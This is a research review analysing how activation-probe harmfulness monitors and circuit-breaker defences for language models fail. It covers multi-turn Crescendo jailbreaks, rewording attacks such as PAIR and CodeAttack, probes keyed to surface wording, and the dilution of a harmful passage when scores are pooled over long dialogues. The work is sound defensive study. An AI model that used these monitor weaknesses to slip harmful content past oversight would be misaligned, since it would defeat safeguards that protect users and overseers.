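The hardened version of Llama used a defence called circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. Instead of training the model to refuse, they fine-tune it so that it can't easily continue a harmful answer once it has started one. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activation on a text $x$ and $h'(x)$ that of the model in training. With harmful texts $x_s$ and ordinary texts $x_r$, the training minimises

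$$c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h(x_s),h'(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\lVert h(x_r)-h'(x_r)\rVert_2 .$$

The first term pushes activations for harmful text until they are at a right angle to their old values. Pushing them further doesn't lower the term, because ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second term keeps activations for ordinary text where they were. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls and $c_r$ rises. When the defence works, the model may break down into repeated fragments partway through a harmful answer, as it did when Bullwinkel and colleagues directly asked for a blog post promoting self-harm.

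Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind a harmful output doesn't depend on the attack that produced it, so a defence that targets this representation should work against unseen attacks. Their tests support this for single-turn conversations, their stated focus. If a long conversation changes the activations behind the same output, their premise doesn't hold in dialogue, and a harmfulness probe that relies on it will fail there too.

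Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran automated Crescendo attacks on ten harmful goals. The table sets their success rates beside those of Zou and colleagues.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests (Zou) | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Average over ten single-turn conditions (Zou) | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Automated Crescendo, all ten goals (Bullwinkel) | 64.2% | 54.2% |
| Crescendo, petrol-bomb manual | 55.6% | 7.1% |
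| Crescendo, firearm conversion | 52.9% | 62.5% |

The 54.2% for Crescendo and the 3.8% for the single-turn conditions come from different requests and different judges. The 3.8% also includes the condition with no attack, and Crescendo had up to ten turns and could back out of a refusal up to ten times. It's fairer to compare the reductions, and the gap there is still large. Circuit breakers cut the success rate of the single-turn conditions by 90% and that of Crescendo by only 16%.

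The results for single goals are much noisier. The team planned 20 attempts per goal and model, but a rate such as 7.1% can't come from 20 attempts, so some apparently weren't counted. The scores that language models gave the attempts also didn't always match the team's own definition of success. The overall figures still strongly suggest that this defence transfers poorly to Crescendo. They don't show why, since a defence trained on one kind of text could also fail because an attack uses unfamiliar wording.

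### Why five successful attacks are weak evidence

Because the scoring was unreliable, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out the attacks for their activation analysis by hand. They used only five, all of which had succeeded against the model with circuit breakers. Circuit breakers move harmful activations away from their usual place, so an attack on that model succeeds only if this shift is absent or too weak. Choosing only successful attacks therefore came close to choosing only those with benign-looking final responses. The analysis leaves out failed attacks, which might have kept their harmful scores.

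The same trend appears in the unmodified Llama. This is better evidence, because nobody had trained that model's activations to jump when the content is harmful. But the hardened model is a fine-tuned copy of the unmodified one, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the trend would appear in another model family.

The experiment also has no benign conversations. It measures the percentage of tokens from harmful responses that a fixed boundary classifies as harmful, so it tests only the miss rate. The falling percentages could reflect a uniform shift in scores, which a new threshold would correct, or a complete loss of the probe's ability to rank harmful content above benign content.

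A general change in score would help explain why the first added turn matters most. The classifiers learned from single exchanges, so only $k=1$ matches the format of their training data. At $k=1$ the final question may also refer to things the model hasn't seen, which makes it an odd baseline.

Ordinary conversations can produce a similar pattern. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, fitted linear probes for four affective concepts, such as sad versus happy, and applied them to 100 ten-turn conversations in each of eight models. Probe scores drifted significantly over the conversation in 28 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, and the change appeared stronger between the first and second turns than later. The average drift was at most 0.64 standard deviations. When the researchers had the models write responses that expressed one pole or the other, the scores still moved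 in the right direction in every combination, with median differences of 2.0 to 6.7 standard deviations. The probes had drifted without losing the distinction. (Martorell and Bianchi scored a different response at each turn, though, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues held the response fixed, so the comparison is loose.)

It's also unclear how far the result applies to linear probes. The best available evidence comes from Zou and colleagues, who trained linear classifiers and small neural networks on the activations of response tokens, using their circuit-breaker data. They stopped the model whenever a classifier flagged a token. Over five single-turn conditions, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with the linear classifier and 6.8% with the neural network. Since the linear classifier picks up nearly the same signal in this setting, I would be surprised if it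 were unaffected by conversation history. But two classifiers that agree on single-turn data can disagree on other data, because training doesn't determine where the boundary lies in regions without examples.

The choice of token is a more serious obstacle. A probe on the final turn is applied to the user's message, before the model has answered, and Zhao and colleagues found the clearest harmfulness signal at the end of that message. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead examined activations from the answer. A model could represent the request as harmful and then write the answer with activations typical of a helpful explanation. Husieva and Alvarez point out this difference, and their finding that harmfulness grows more separable over the user's turns doesn't directly contradict Bullwinkel and colleagues' result.

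### Factuality that reverses during a conversation

Better evidence that a linear direction can fail during a conversation concerns factuality rather than harmfulness. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, January 2026) studied how Gemma 3 27B encodes factuality. The researchers wrote yes/no questions, half with "Yes" as the correct answer, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They then used logistic regression on the activations at the answer token to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

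To summarise the result they use a margin score. If $\phi(q,a)$ is the classifier's score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the correct and incorrect answers, then

$$\mathrm{margin}=\sum_{q}\big[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\big].$$

A positive margin means that correct answers score higher on balance, and a negative margin means that the order has reversed. Like AUROC, the margin doesn't change if a conversation adds the same amount to every score, so it isn't affected by the uniform shifts that could explain the Microsoft result. Changing the threshold can't fix a negative margin.

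The first test used a direction fitted on questions with no other context. The researchers then preceded new questions with a short exchange in which the user announces that today is "opposite day" and the model gives two wrong answers. The margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative over the next two turns. A direction fitted on ethics questions reversed in the same way. Both reversals also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

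Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these directions had never tracked truth or ethics as such. In an ordinary context, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give, so a classifier can't distinguish between them. On opposite day the two answers differ, and Gemma's accuracy on generic factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. A harmfulness probe has a similar problem if its harmful training prompts are also the ones the model refuses.

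For the later tests, the researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to the training data and looked for a direction that worked in both settings. They replayed two conversations to Gemma that it hadn't taken part in. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually presents itself as a god. The margin stayed roughly the same for questions about basic science but became negative for questions on the subject of the conversation. Directions fitted only in an empty context gave similar results, so the extra training data neither caused the reversal nor prevented it.

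The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on the chakra questions and from 86.4% to 36.4% on the consciousness questions, but it still answered 95.0% of generic factual questions correctly after either conversation. The consciousness labels are disputable because they count the model's denials of having experiences as factual. The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because its answers are less ambiguous.

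The representations shifted in much the same way when the team repeated the user's side of the consciousness discussion and let Gemma write its own replies, so it made little difference who had written the conversation. Stories had a much weaker effect. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model's turn contained one, the factuality scores hardly moved. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved them somewhat more, but still less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the representations follow the role the model is playing, and that the model takes on that role less strongly in clearly labelled fiction.

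The reversals were also somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma, and the 4B version showed little reliable change. With only one model family, it's hard to say whether this is due to size itself or to the smaller model being worse at using a long context. Either way, finding no reversals in a small model would be weak evidence that a large one has none.

The main limitation is the small number of conversations, since each needs its own set of questions. The researchers also can't rule out that asking a question changes the representation they want to measure. Martorell and Bianchi found that inserting a rating question moved their probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the conversation's actual next message. But the margin compares two answers to the same question, so any shift common to both cancels out.

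### From factuality to harmfulness

These experiments show that a direction can reverse within one conversation, even if it separates the classes well beforehand and its training included a context designed to confuse it. They don't include a harmfulness probe, but they mean that the claim that a single-turn harmfulness direction keeps its meaning in dialogue has to be demonstrated. *Representations in Motion* (2026) places the finding in a growing body of work on representations that reorganise as context accumulates, so it is unlikely to be specific to two unusual conversations.

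A multi-turn test of a harmfulness probe has to use harmful requests on the conversation's own subject, because the early turns of an attack are about what the last turn asks for. If harmfulness behaves as factuality does, generic questions will stay stable, and the probe would pass a test that placed standard harmful prompts after unrelated dialogue. Passing that test would not show that the probe works on attacks. The test can probably use saved transcripts from other models, because authorship mattered little for factuality.

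Two differences also suggest that harmfulness would be more stable. Whether a chatbot should claim to have experiences depends on the character it is playing, but a request for weapon instructions is harmful whatever the character. Zhao and colleagues' direction at the end of the user's message was also largely separate from what the model did next, whereas the factuality reversals accompanied changes in the model's answers. The ethics result does little to connect the factuality findings to harmfulness, because Lampinen and colleagues tested ethics only on opposite day, when the instructions told the model to give the wrong answer, and not in the longer conversations.

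### A lost distinction or a direction that no longer fits

Those who think the harmfulness signal remains readable can reasonably reply that a score moving towards "benign" may show only that the classifier no longer fits the activations. The model may still distinguish harmful from harmless content in some other way.

Suppose a probe's score is the first of an input's two coordinates. When inputs are presented alone, harmful ones lie at $(2,0)$ and harmless ones at $(-2,0)$, so the probe separates them perfectly. After a long conversation, harmful inputs lie at $(-2,1)$ and harmless ones at $(-2,-1)$. Both then score −2, so the probe classifies everything as benign and its AUROC is 0.5, although a new probe on the second coordinate would separate them perfectly.

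*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that when a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't recover. Failure is even weaker evidence that the information is missing when researchers fit the classifier to single exchanges and never refit it. Bullwinkel and colleagues' neural networks could draw more complicated boundaries than a linear probe, but those boundaries were also fixed after training.

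*Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gives an example outside harmfulness of a direction that appears to move in this way. It studies agreement in multi-turn discussions and trains a separate classifier for each turn. The classifiers' directions change systematically, and each is most similar to those of neighbouring turns. Some of that similarity may be due to neighbouring turns sharing most of their text, and the study required only five examples of each class to include a turn. Still, the pattern looks more like gradual movement than a signal that disappears.

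Even if this reply is right, the original probe still misses the attack, and the reply doesn't explain why the model's behaviour changes. Gemma's answers about chakras changed along with the factuality scores. The layers that turn activations into an answer have fixed weights, just as the probe does, so something in the activations that the model itself uses had evidently changed.

But a model can change which distinctions it uses without losing the earlier ones. In another of Lampinen and colleagues' tests, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the factuality scores swing back and forth as the model takes each side. After the chakra conversation, adding a single exchange in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the scores much of the way back, though not far enough to restore a clearly positive margin. Such a quick recovery means the model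 probably had not discarded the distinction.

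## The view that single-turn probes learn wording and fail before any conversation begins

People who disagree about what a conversation does to the harmfulness signal assume that the probe has learned to detect harmfulness. Sceptics doubt this and think a probe trained on isolated prompts mostly learns how the harmful ones are worded. In their view, the probe fails on any text that is worded differently, including conversations.

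### Failures on unfamiliar single prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin, and took the last token's activation in the last layer as its input. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, accuracy exceeded 98% in every case.

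The team then tested the probes on new datasets. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The table gives the percentage of prompts in three test datasets that the probes flagged as harmful, for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
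|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 12.4 | 21.0 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.2 | 2.5 | 6.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe this as a drop in accuracy of 15 to 99 percentage points, but across all seven models the drop was 56 to 99 points on the two harmful datasets and 4 to 21 points on the harmless one. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, whatever they asked for.

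These figures depend on a fixed boundary, so they don't show how much the ranking suffered. Suppose a probe flags a share $f$ of the harmless prompts and a share $t$ of the harmful ones. A flagged harmful prompt always outscores an unflagged harmless one, and a flagged harmless prompt always outscores an unflagged harmful one. The remaining pairs could go either way, so

$$(1-f)\,t\;\le\;\mathrm{AUROC}\;\le\;1-f(1-t).$$

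For Llama 3.1 8B with BeaverTailsEval, the results on Dolly and HarmBench are consistent with an AUROC anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90. Part of the collapse may therefore be a general fall in scores that a new threshold would correct. But in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts, which couldn't happen if its ranking of prompts were intact.

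### How a probe can reach 98% without detecting harm

High accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets shows only that the probe can tell those datasets apart, possibly by a trivial difference. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt does. Checking the final punctuation mark is enough for an AUROC above 0.99. A probe that reads the last token of an AdvBench prompt reads the activation at the full stop.

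A small example shows why a probe would rely on such a cue even when the model does represent harm. Let an activation be $(h,\,3c)$, where $h$ is 1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and $c$ is 1 if a stylistic cue is present and −1 if it isn't. In the training data the cue appears in every harmful prompt and no harmless one, so $c=h$. The difference of means then points along $(1,3)$, as does the solution of regularised logistic regression, because all the training points lie on that line. The score is

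$$s=h+9c.$$

Training prompts score 10 or −10, so the probe classifies them all correctly. But it misses a harmful prompt without the cue, which scores −8, and flags a harmless prompt with the cue, which scores 8.

How much AUROC falls depends on the test set. If no test prompt has the cue, harmful prompts score −8 and harmless ones −10, so the ranking is perfect even though a threshold of zero misses every harmful prompt. If half of the harmless prompts have the cue and none of the harmful ones do, AUROC falls to 0.5. A probe that relies mostly on wording can therefore look like one that only needs a new threshold, as long as the wording doesn't vary within the test set.

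Wang and colleagues found many surface cues in their datasets. A naive Bayes classifier using only counts of words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95% accuracy. Probes on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, reached 94% to 98%. Surface cues were therefore enough for high accuracy, though this doesn't prove that the last-layer probes used them.

### Harmless prompts with harmful phrasing

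To find out what the probes relied on, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in four datasets with harmless content while keeping the grammar. A question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. For two of the datasets, GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, and the share flagged fell to at most 17%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns and trigger words.

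The paraphrasing result is weaker evidence than it seems. These probes tended to classify unfamiliar text as harmless even when it was harmful, so any rewording might have lowered the share flagged. Paraphrasing the harmful originals and checking whether the probes still flagged them would have been more informative. The replacement step is also a problem because GPT-4o was told to use harmless words that sound or look like the harmful ones, so some of the results may have read like misspelt harmful prompts.

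The failure also comes from the probes, not the models. When the team asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, the models classified at least 96.5% correctly on each of four datasets. The training data did not require the probes to use whatever the models rely on for that answer.

### Larger and cleaner training sets

Two datasets are a poor basis for a probe, and a broader collection helps. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts, then left each one out of training in turn and tested on it. For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the held-out datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. This loss is substantial, but the probes still rank malicious prompts above benign ones often enough to be useful.

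In this collection, 11 of the datasets contain only one class, so a prompt's source often reveals its label. A classifier using the model's activations could identify the dataset with up to 96.6% accuracy. But standard remedies for this kind of shortcut, such as reweighting the samples or projecting out part of the activation space, didn't close the gap, so dataset recognition may be only part of the explanation.

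Llorente-Saguer reports better transfer after stripping the final punctuation from every prompt. He fitted a direction to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts in each of 12 small models and averaged its score over the models. The AUROC was 0.96 for ranking harmful prompts from HarmBench or JailbreakBench above Alpaca instructions, and about 0.98 for ranking them above XSTest's safe prompts.

The XSTest result seems to count against the sceptics' view, since a probe that reacts to alarming words should struggle there. Oddly, though, the probe separated these deliberately difficult prompts more easily than everyday instructions. XSTest's safe prompts are mostly questions, whereas the harmful benchmarks consist largely of commands, so the probe's direction may partly reflect that difference.

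### Wording matched across both classes

It's more convincing to train and test a probe on harmful and harmless prompts that contain the same alarming words. Tsatsos did this with XSTest and compared the probes with text-only classifiers. The best text classifier had an AUROC of 0.73, which was 0.15 to 0.20 below the probes, so the probes used more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, which wasn't used in training, the text classifier reached 0.64 and the probes' lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

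At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. But on the base models they also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign prompts that sound harmful, and 38% to 68% when Tsatsos applied the same probes to the distilled models.

Tsatsos mainly wanted to know whether a probe still works after a change of model, and the results are reassuring. Despite the rotations of up to 35°, AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053 across XSTest and OR-Bench. (Distillation rotated directions fitted to unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", by similar amounts.) Switching from XSTest to OR-Bench, by contrast, had worsened the ranking, and the threshold had stopped working. New prompts therefore degraded these probes more than a new model did, as the sceptics would expect.

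### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models can often classify a request correctly when asked, so one possible remedy is to ask before reading the probe. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) add a short instruction after the user's message telling the model to classify it, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. The model processes the instruction on a temporary branch of its cached computation, so its reply to the user stays the same. They tested three models on datasets left out of training, nine of which contained malicious prompts.

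The table gives the averages over those nine datasets, without and with the instruction. The last two columns show the share of malicious prompts caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Model | Gain in AUROC (points) | Caught without instruction | Caught with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.8 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3.2 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.6 | 30% | 35% |

Llama's AUROC rose from 0.898 to 0.936, closing a little over a third of the gap to a perfect 1.0. The gains at the strict threshold are large, but even the best of these probes misses about half of the malicious prompts.

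The reason for the improvement isn't clear. An instruction to sort messages into classes "A" and "B", with no meaning attached to either, improved the ranking about as much as one that named the classes "malicious" and "benign". An instruction just to read the message carefully didn't improve Llama's average AUROC, so giving the probe the same final words to read each time wasn't enough. Naming the real classes mattered at the strict threshold, where the "A" and "B" version lowered Llama's detection rate by 8 points.

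David and Fomin's results show that a better reading point can recover some of the lost generalisation, at least on single prompts. They don't claim that the improved probe detects harmfulness itself, and they describe any extension to multi-turn input as conjecture.

### Probes for narrower targets

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for one kind of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts in its category and ten harmless ones. Mean accuracy on held-out data was 0.89 for probes on the residual stream and 0.90 for probes on the output of the attention blocks. On HarmBench and a set of school maths problems, it fell to 0.60 and 0.65.

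The team flagged a prompt if any of the 55 probes flagged it, which should make missed harmful prompts less likely. The residual-stream probes still usually missed many HarmBench prompts, possibly because some of the highest-scoring words had little to do with harm. The weapons probe gave high scores to "terrorism", but also to "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman".

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, studied a different target, whether a jailbreak succeeds. They applied 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the last token of the resulting prompts. When training included all the methods, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for two others. When they left out one of the ten most successful methods, mean accuracy on that method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than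 chance. Ministral 8B was an exception, and its probes transferred consistently better.

Every request in this dataset is harmful, so the result doesn't show that harmfulness probes fail in the same way. But it suggests that how an attack presents a request can change which features predict the attack's success, so a probe that predicts success on one family of attacks may fail on another. The uneven transfer that Husieva and Alvarez found between multi-turn attack frameworks could be a version of the same problem.

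### Matched pairs and steering

Word matching alone can't explain everything that harmfulness probes do. On XSTest, or on the topic-matched JailbreakBench pairs that Husieva and Alvarez used, a probe has to use something else to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments are even stronger evidence, because steering along a direction that encoded only phrasing shouldn't change the model's answer about whether an instruction could cause harm.

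*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) offers another argument against the sceptics. Probes trained on examples inserted into templates performed almost as well as probes trained on exact model messages, which the paper takes as evidence that the probes had learned harmfulness rather than formatting. This makes overfitting to the template unlikely, but the examples could still contain stylistic patterns specific to their source datasets.

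Steering can show that a direction influences the model, but not that a prompt's score along that direction is accurate. Shah and colleagues steered Llama along the main direction shared by their 55 probes and cut the success rate of AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak, from 94% to 50%. Yet the probes themselves generalised poorly. A direction can combine some information about harm with a good deal of dataset-specific wording, and we can't tell how much of each it contains from its effect on behaviour.

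### The reworded-prompt prediction

If wording is the problem, a probe that fails on conversations should fail about as badly on single prompts that make the same requests in the same style. Let $A_0$ be the probe's AUROC on plain single prompts, $A_C$ its AUROC on conversations, and $A_W$ its AUROC on the reworded single prompts. The sceptics' prediction is

$$A_0-A_W\;\approx\;A_0-A_C.$$

If the conversation history causes the failure instead, $A_W$ should stay close to $A_0$ while $A_C$ falls. The same comparison works for the miss rate at a fixed threshold. None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison directly, although several make part of it.

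Rewording can defeat a probe even when there is no conversation history. Zhao and colleagues' Latent Guard, for example, missed many single-prompt jailbreaks that used persuasion. *HARC* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the attack. DAN, which asks the model to play an unrestricted character, left the harmfulness signal in the prompt intact but suppressed the refusal signal. PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, pushed the harmfulness score below zero. CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both signals so far that its prompts resembled benign ones. These results show that wording alone can make a probe fail, but not that it accounts for all of the performance lost in conversations.

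Husieva and Alvarez come closest to a direct test. They gave the model either only the final turn of an attack or the entire conversation joined into a single user message. Both changes generally lowered AUROC compared with the full conversation. Removing the earlier turns should have raised AUROC if those turns obscured the harm, and should have made little difference if only the wording of the last message mattered.

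However, a final turn differs from a reworded request because it may refer back to earlier messages, so removing those messages can also remove part of the harm. The comparison also used directions fitted to attack conversations, not a fixed probe trained on single prompts.

The single-message condition keeps all the content but removes the turn boundaries, so the drop in AUROC suggests that the boundaries matter to some extent. Husieva and Alvarez note that Bullwinkel and colleagues found something different at the response tokens, where compressing a Crescendo conversation into one prompt produced representations similar to those of the full conversation. That would mean a probe can fail without any dialogue, as the sceptics claim. But the compressed prompt contains both the earlier content and the attacker's style, so either could be the cause.

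## How scores from many tokens and turns are combined

A probe scores one activation at a time, but a long dialogue contains thousands, so a filter needs a pooling rule to combine the scores into one. A poor rule can make a sound probe direction look as if it failed to transfer. A rule can also make transfer look better than it is, because it may catch more attacks only by flagging more dialogues overall, including harmless ones.

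### Four pooling rules

Let $s_t = w\cdot x_t + b$ be the probe's score at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. The simplest rule takes the mean:

$$S_{\text{mean}}=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_t .$$

For a linear probe, the average of the token scores equals the score of the average activation. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) scores each token before averaging, which lets researchers see which tokens raised the result.

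The second rule keeps an exponential moving average and takes its highest value:

$$m_t=\alpha s_t+(1-\alpha)\,m_{t-1},\qquad m_0=0,\qquad S_{\text{EMA}}=\max_t m_t .$$

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, proposed this rule at Anthropic with $\alpha=0.5$. Half of $m_t$ then comes from the current token and a quarter from the one before it, so the last four tokens account for about 94%. (They first convert each score to a value between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of one extreme token. Google DeepMind's version averages the raw scores.)

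A rolling mean gives equal weight to every token in a window of fixed width $W$. The rule takes the highest such mean:

$$S_{\text{roll}}=\max_{t\ge W}\ \frac1W\sum_{j=t-W+1}^{t}s_j .$$

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, introduced it for activation probes, with a window of 40 tokens.

Attention pooling learns the weights. One vector $q$ determines how much each token counts, and another vector $v$ gives the token's score:

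$$S_{\text{att}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_{u=1}^{T}e^{q\cdot x_u}} .$$

### A short harmful passage in a long dialogue

Suppose that 40 consecutive tokens in a 2,000-token dialogue contain a harmful request and score +6, while all the others score −1. The filter flags any text with a pooled score above zero. The mean is

$$\frac{40\cdot 6+1960\cdot(-1)}{2000}=-0.86,$$

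so the filter misses the request. A ten-token window inside the request has a mean of +6, so a rolling maximum catches it with the same probe. The mean would have caught the request too in any text shorter than 280 tokens, since it takes 240 tokens at −1 to cancel 40 at +6.

The next table adds two other 2,000-token dialogues in which the high-scoring tokens don't form a passage.

| Tokens that score +6 | Mean | Moving average, then maximum | Ten-token rolling maximum |
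|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in a row | −0.86 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| One stray token | −1.00 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| 40, each 50 tokens apart | −0.86 | 2.5 | −0.3 |

One stray high-scoring token is enough to make the moving average flag a dialogue, because the average depends mostly on the last few tokens. The rolling maximum isn't triggered by the stray token, but it also misses the 40 scattered high-scoring tokens, and a harmful goal spread over many turns could produce a similar pattern.

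Attention pooling can overcome dilution if the weights are uneven enough. If each token of the 40-token request receives $e^a$ times the weight of any other token, the pooled score is positive only when $240\,e^a>1960$, which requires $a$ to exceed 2.1. In a text of 900,000 tokens, $a$ would have to exceed 8.2. Nothing in training on short texts favors weights that extreme.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that pooling can matter this much. They trained probes to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons, then applied either the mean or the moving-average rule at evaluation, with the same training procedure for both. With the mean, the probe did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier they tested, which costs about 0.6% as much to run as the largest model. With the moving average, it ranked between classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much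 as the largest model. The comparison covered false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range that matters most for a deployed filter. The team suggests that dangerous content may be such a small fraction of a long input that the rest obscures it. The test inputs were prompts, but this explanation also applies to dialogues.

### More windows, more false alarms

A maximum has a cost that also grows with length. If each of $n$ independent windows has a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the probability that a harmless text triggers at least one is

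$$1-(1-p)^n .$$

At $p=0.1\%$, a harmless 100-token prompt, which contains ten separate ten-token windows, has about a 1% chance of being flagged. A 2,000-token dialogue contains 200 such windows, so a threshold that seems strict on the prompt could flag about 18% of harmless dialogues of this length.

Raising the threshold fixes this but causes more misses. To bring the false-positive rate for 200 windows back to 1%, each window's rate must fall to about 0.005%. If window scores follow a bell curve, the threshold must rise from 3.1 to 3.9 standard deviations above the harmless mean. For an attack whose one harmful window averages 4 standard deviations above that mean, the chance that this window scores below the threshold rises from 18% to 46%.

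Real windows aren't independent, because neighbouring ones overlap and a whole dialogue may share a subject and a style. The false positive rate therefore usually grows more slowly than the formula predicts. Shared features can also cause false positives, since a harmless dialogue about computer security may score high throughout.

The same calculation applies to turns. A filter that checks every user message and stops the conversation at the first flag is in effect taking a maximum over turns. With a 1% false alarm rate per turn and independent errors, a harmless ten-turn conversation has a 9.6% chance of being flagged. Some detectors instead accumulate the changes in activations between turns.

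Taking the maximum score also doesn't suit every label. McKenzie and colleagues probed Llama 3.3 70B for "high-stakes" interactions, in which the model's output could have serious consequences. They trained the probes on synthetic data and tested them on other datasets, some of them multi-turn. Attention, the mean, and a rule that weights tokens by their own scores worked best. The two maximum rules came close on one set of medical dialogues but generally did worse, and reading only the last token consistently did poorly. They suggest that whether an interaction is high-stakes often depends on context from the whole conversation. Harm that emerges only over several turns may be closer to this case than to a single explicit request.

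A probe can also seem to transfer poorly because it is scored on different token positions from those it was fitted on. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment to last-token activations in three models. For both concepts and in every model, the last token's score separated the classes better than the maximum score over all tokens. The texts weren't dialogues, so conversation history didn't cause the loss. A direction fitted at the end of a prompt may give unreliable scores in the middle of a sentence, and taking the maximum selects the largest of those errors.

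### Google DeepMind's probes for cyber misuse

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares pooling rules on conversations. The team wanted to use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The multi-turn attacks are synthetic conversations that start with benign or ambiguous security questions and escalate until they are explicitly malicious. The multi-turn hard negatives follow a similar pattern but never become malicious.

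The team included synthetic multi-turn data in training, so this isn't a pure test of transfer from single prompts. An appendix lists 3,175 training examples, 41 of which are multi-turn attacks. According to the paper's overview, training also included multi-turn hard negatives made by joining single-turn conversations, but the appendix doesn't list them separately. These multi-turn examples may have contributed to any good results on conversations here, and any poor results occurred despite them.

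The threshold is closer to a transfer test. For each probe, the team chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates on validation data:

$$\tau^*=\arg\min_\tau\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{error}_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight is 50 for false positives on ordinary benign prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. According to the overview, validation used only short attacks and short ordinary prompts. One extra percentage point of false positives on the ordinary prompts then counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. (The appendix also lists 80 multi-turn conversations in the validation split, so the paper isn't entirely consistent about whether multi-turn data influenced the threshold.)

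The next table gives error rates in per cent on the test data. The selected probe is the one the team used for its further experiments. It passes each activation through a small neural network, computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows, and takes the maximum. The last row is for a language model the team prompted to classify the text.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn hard negatives flagged |
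|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69 | 1.05 | 63.32 | 8.20 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 11.37 | 1.01 | 5.41 | 75.41 |
| Selected attention probe | 8.58 | 0.7 | 26.25 | 11.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58 | 0.3 | 13.51 | 19.67 |

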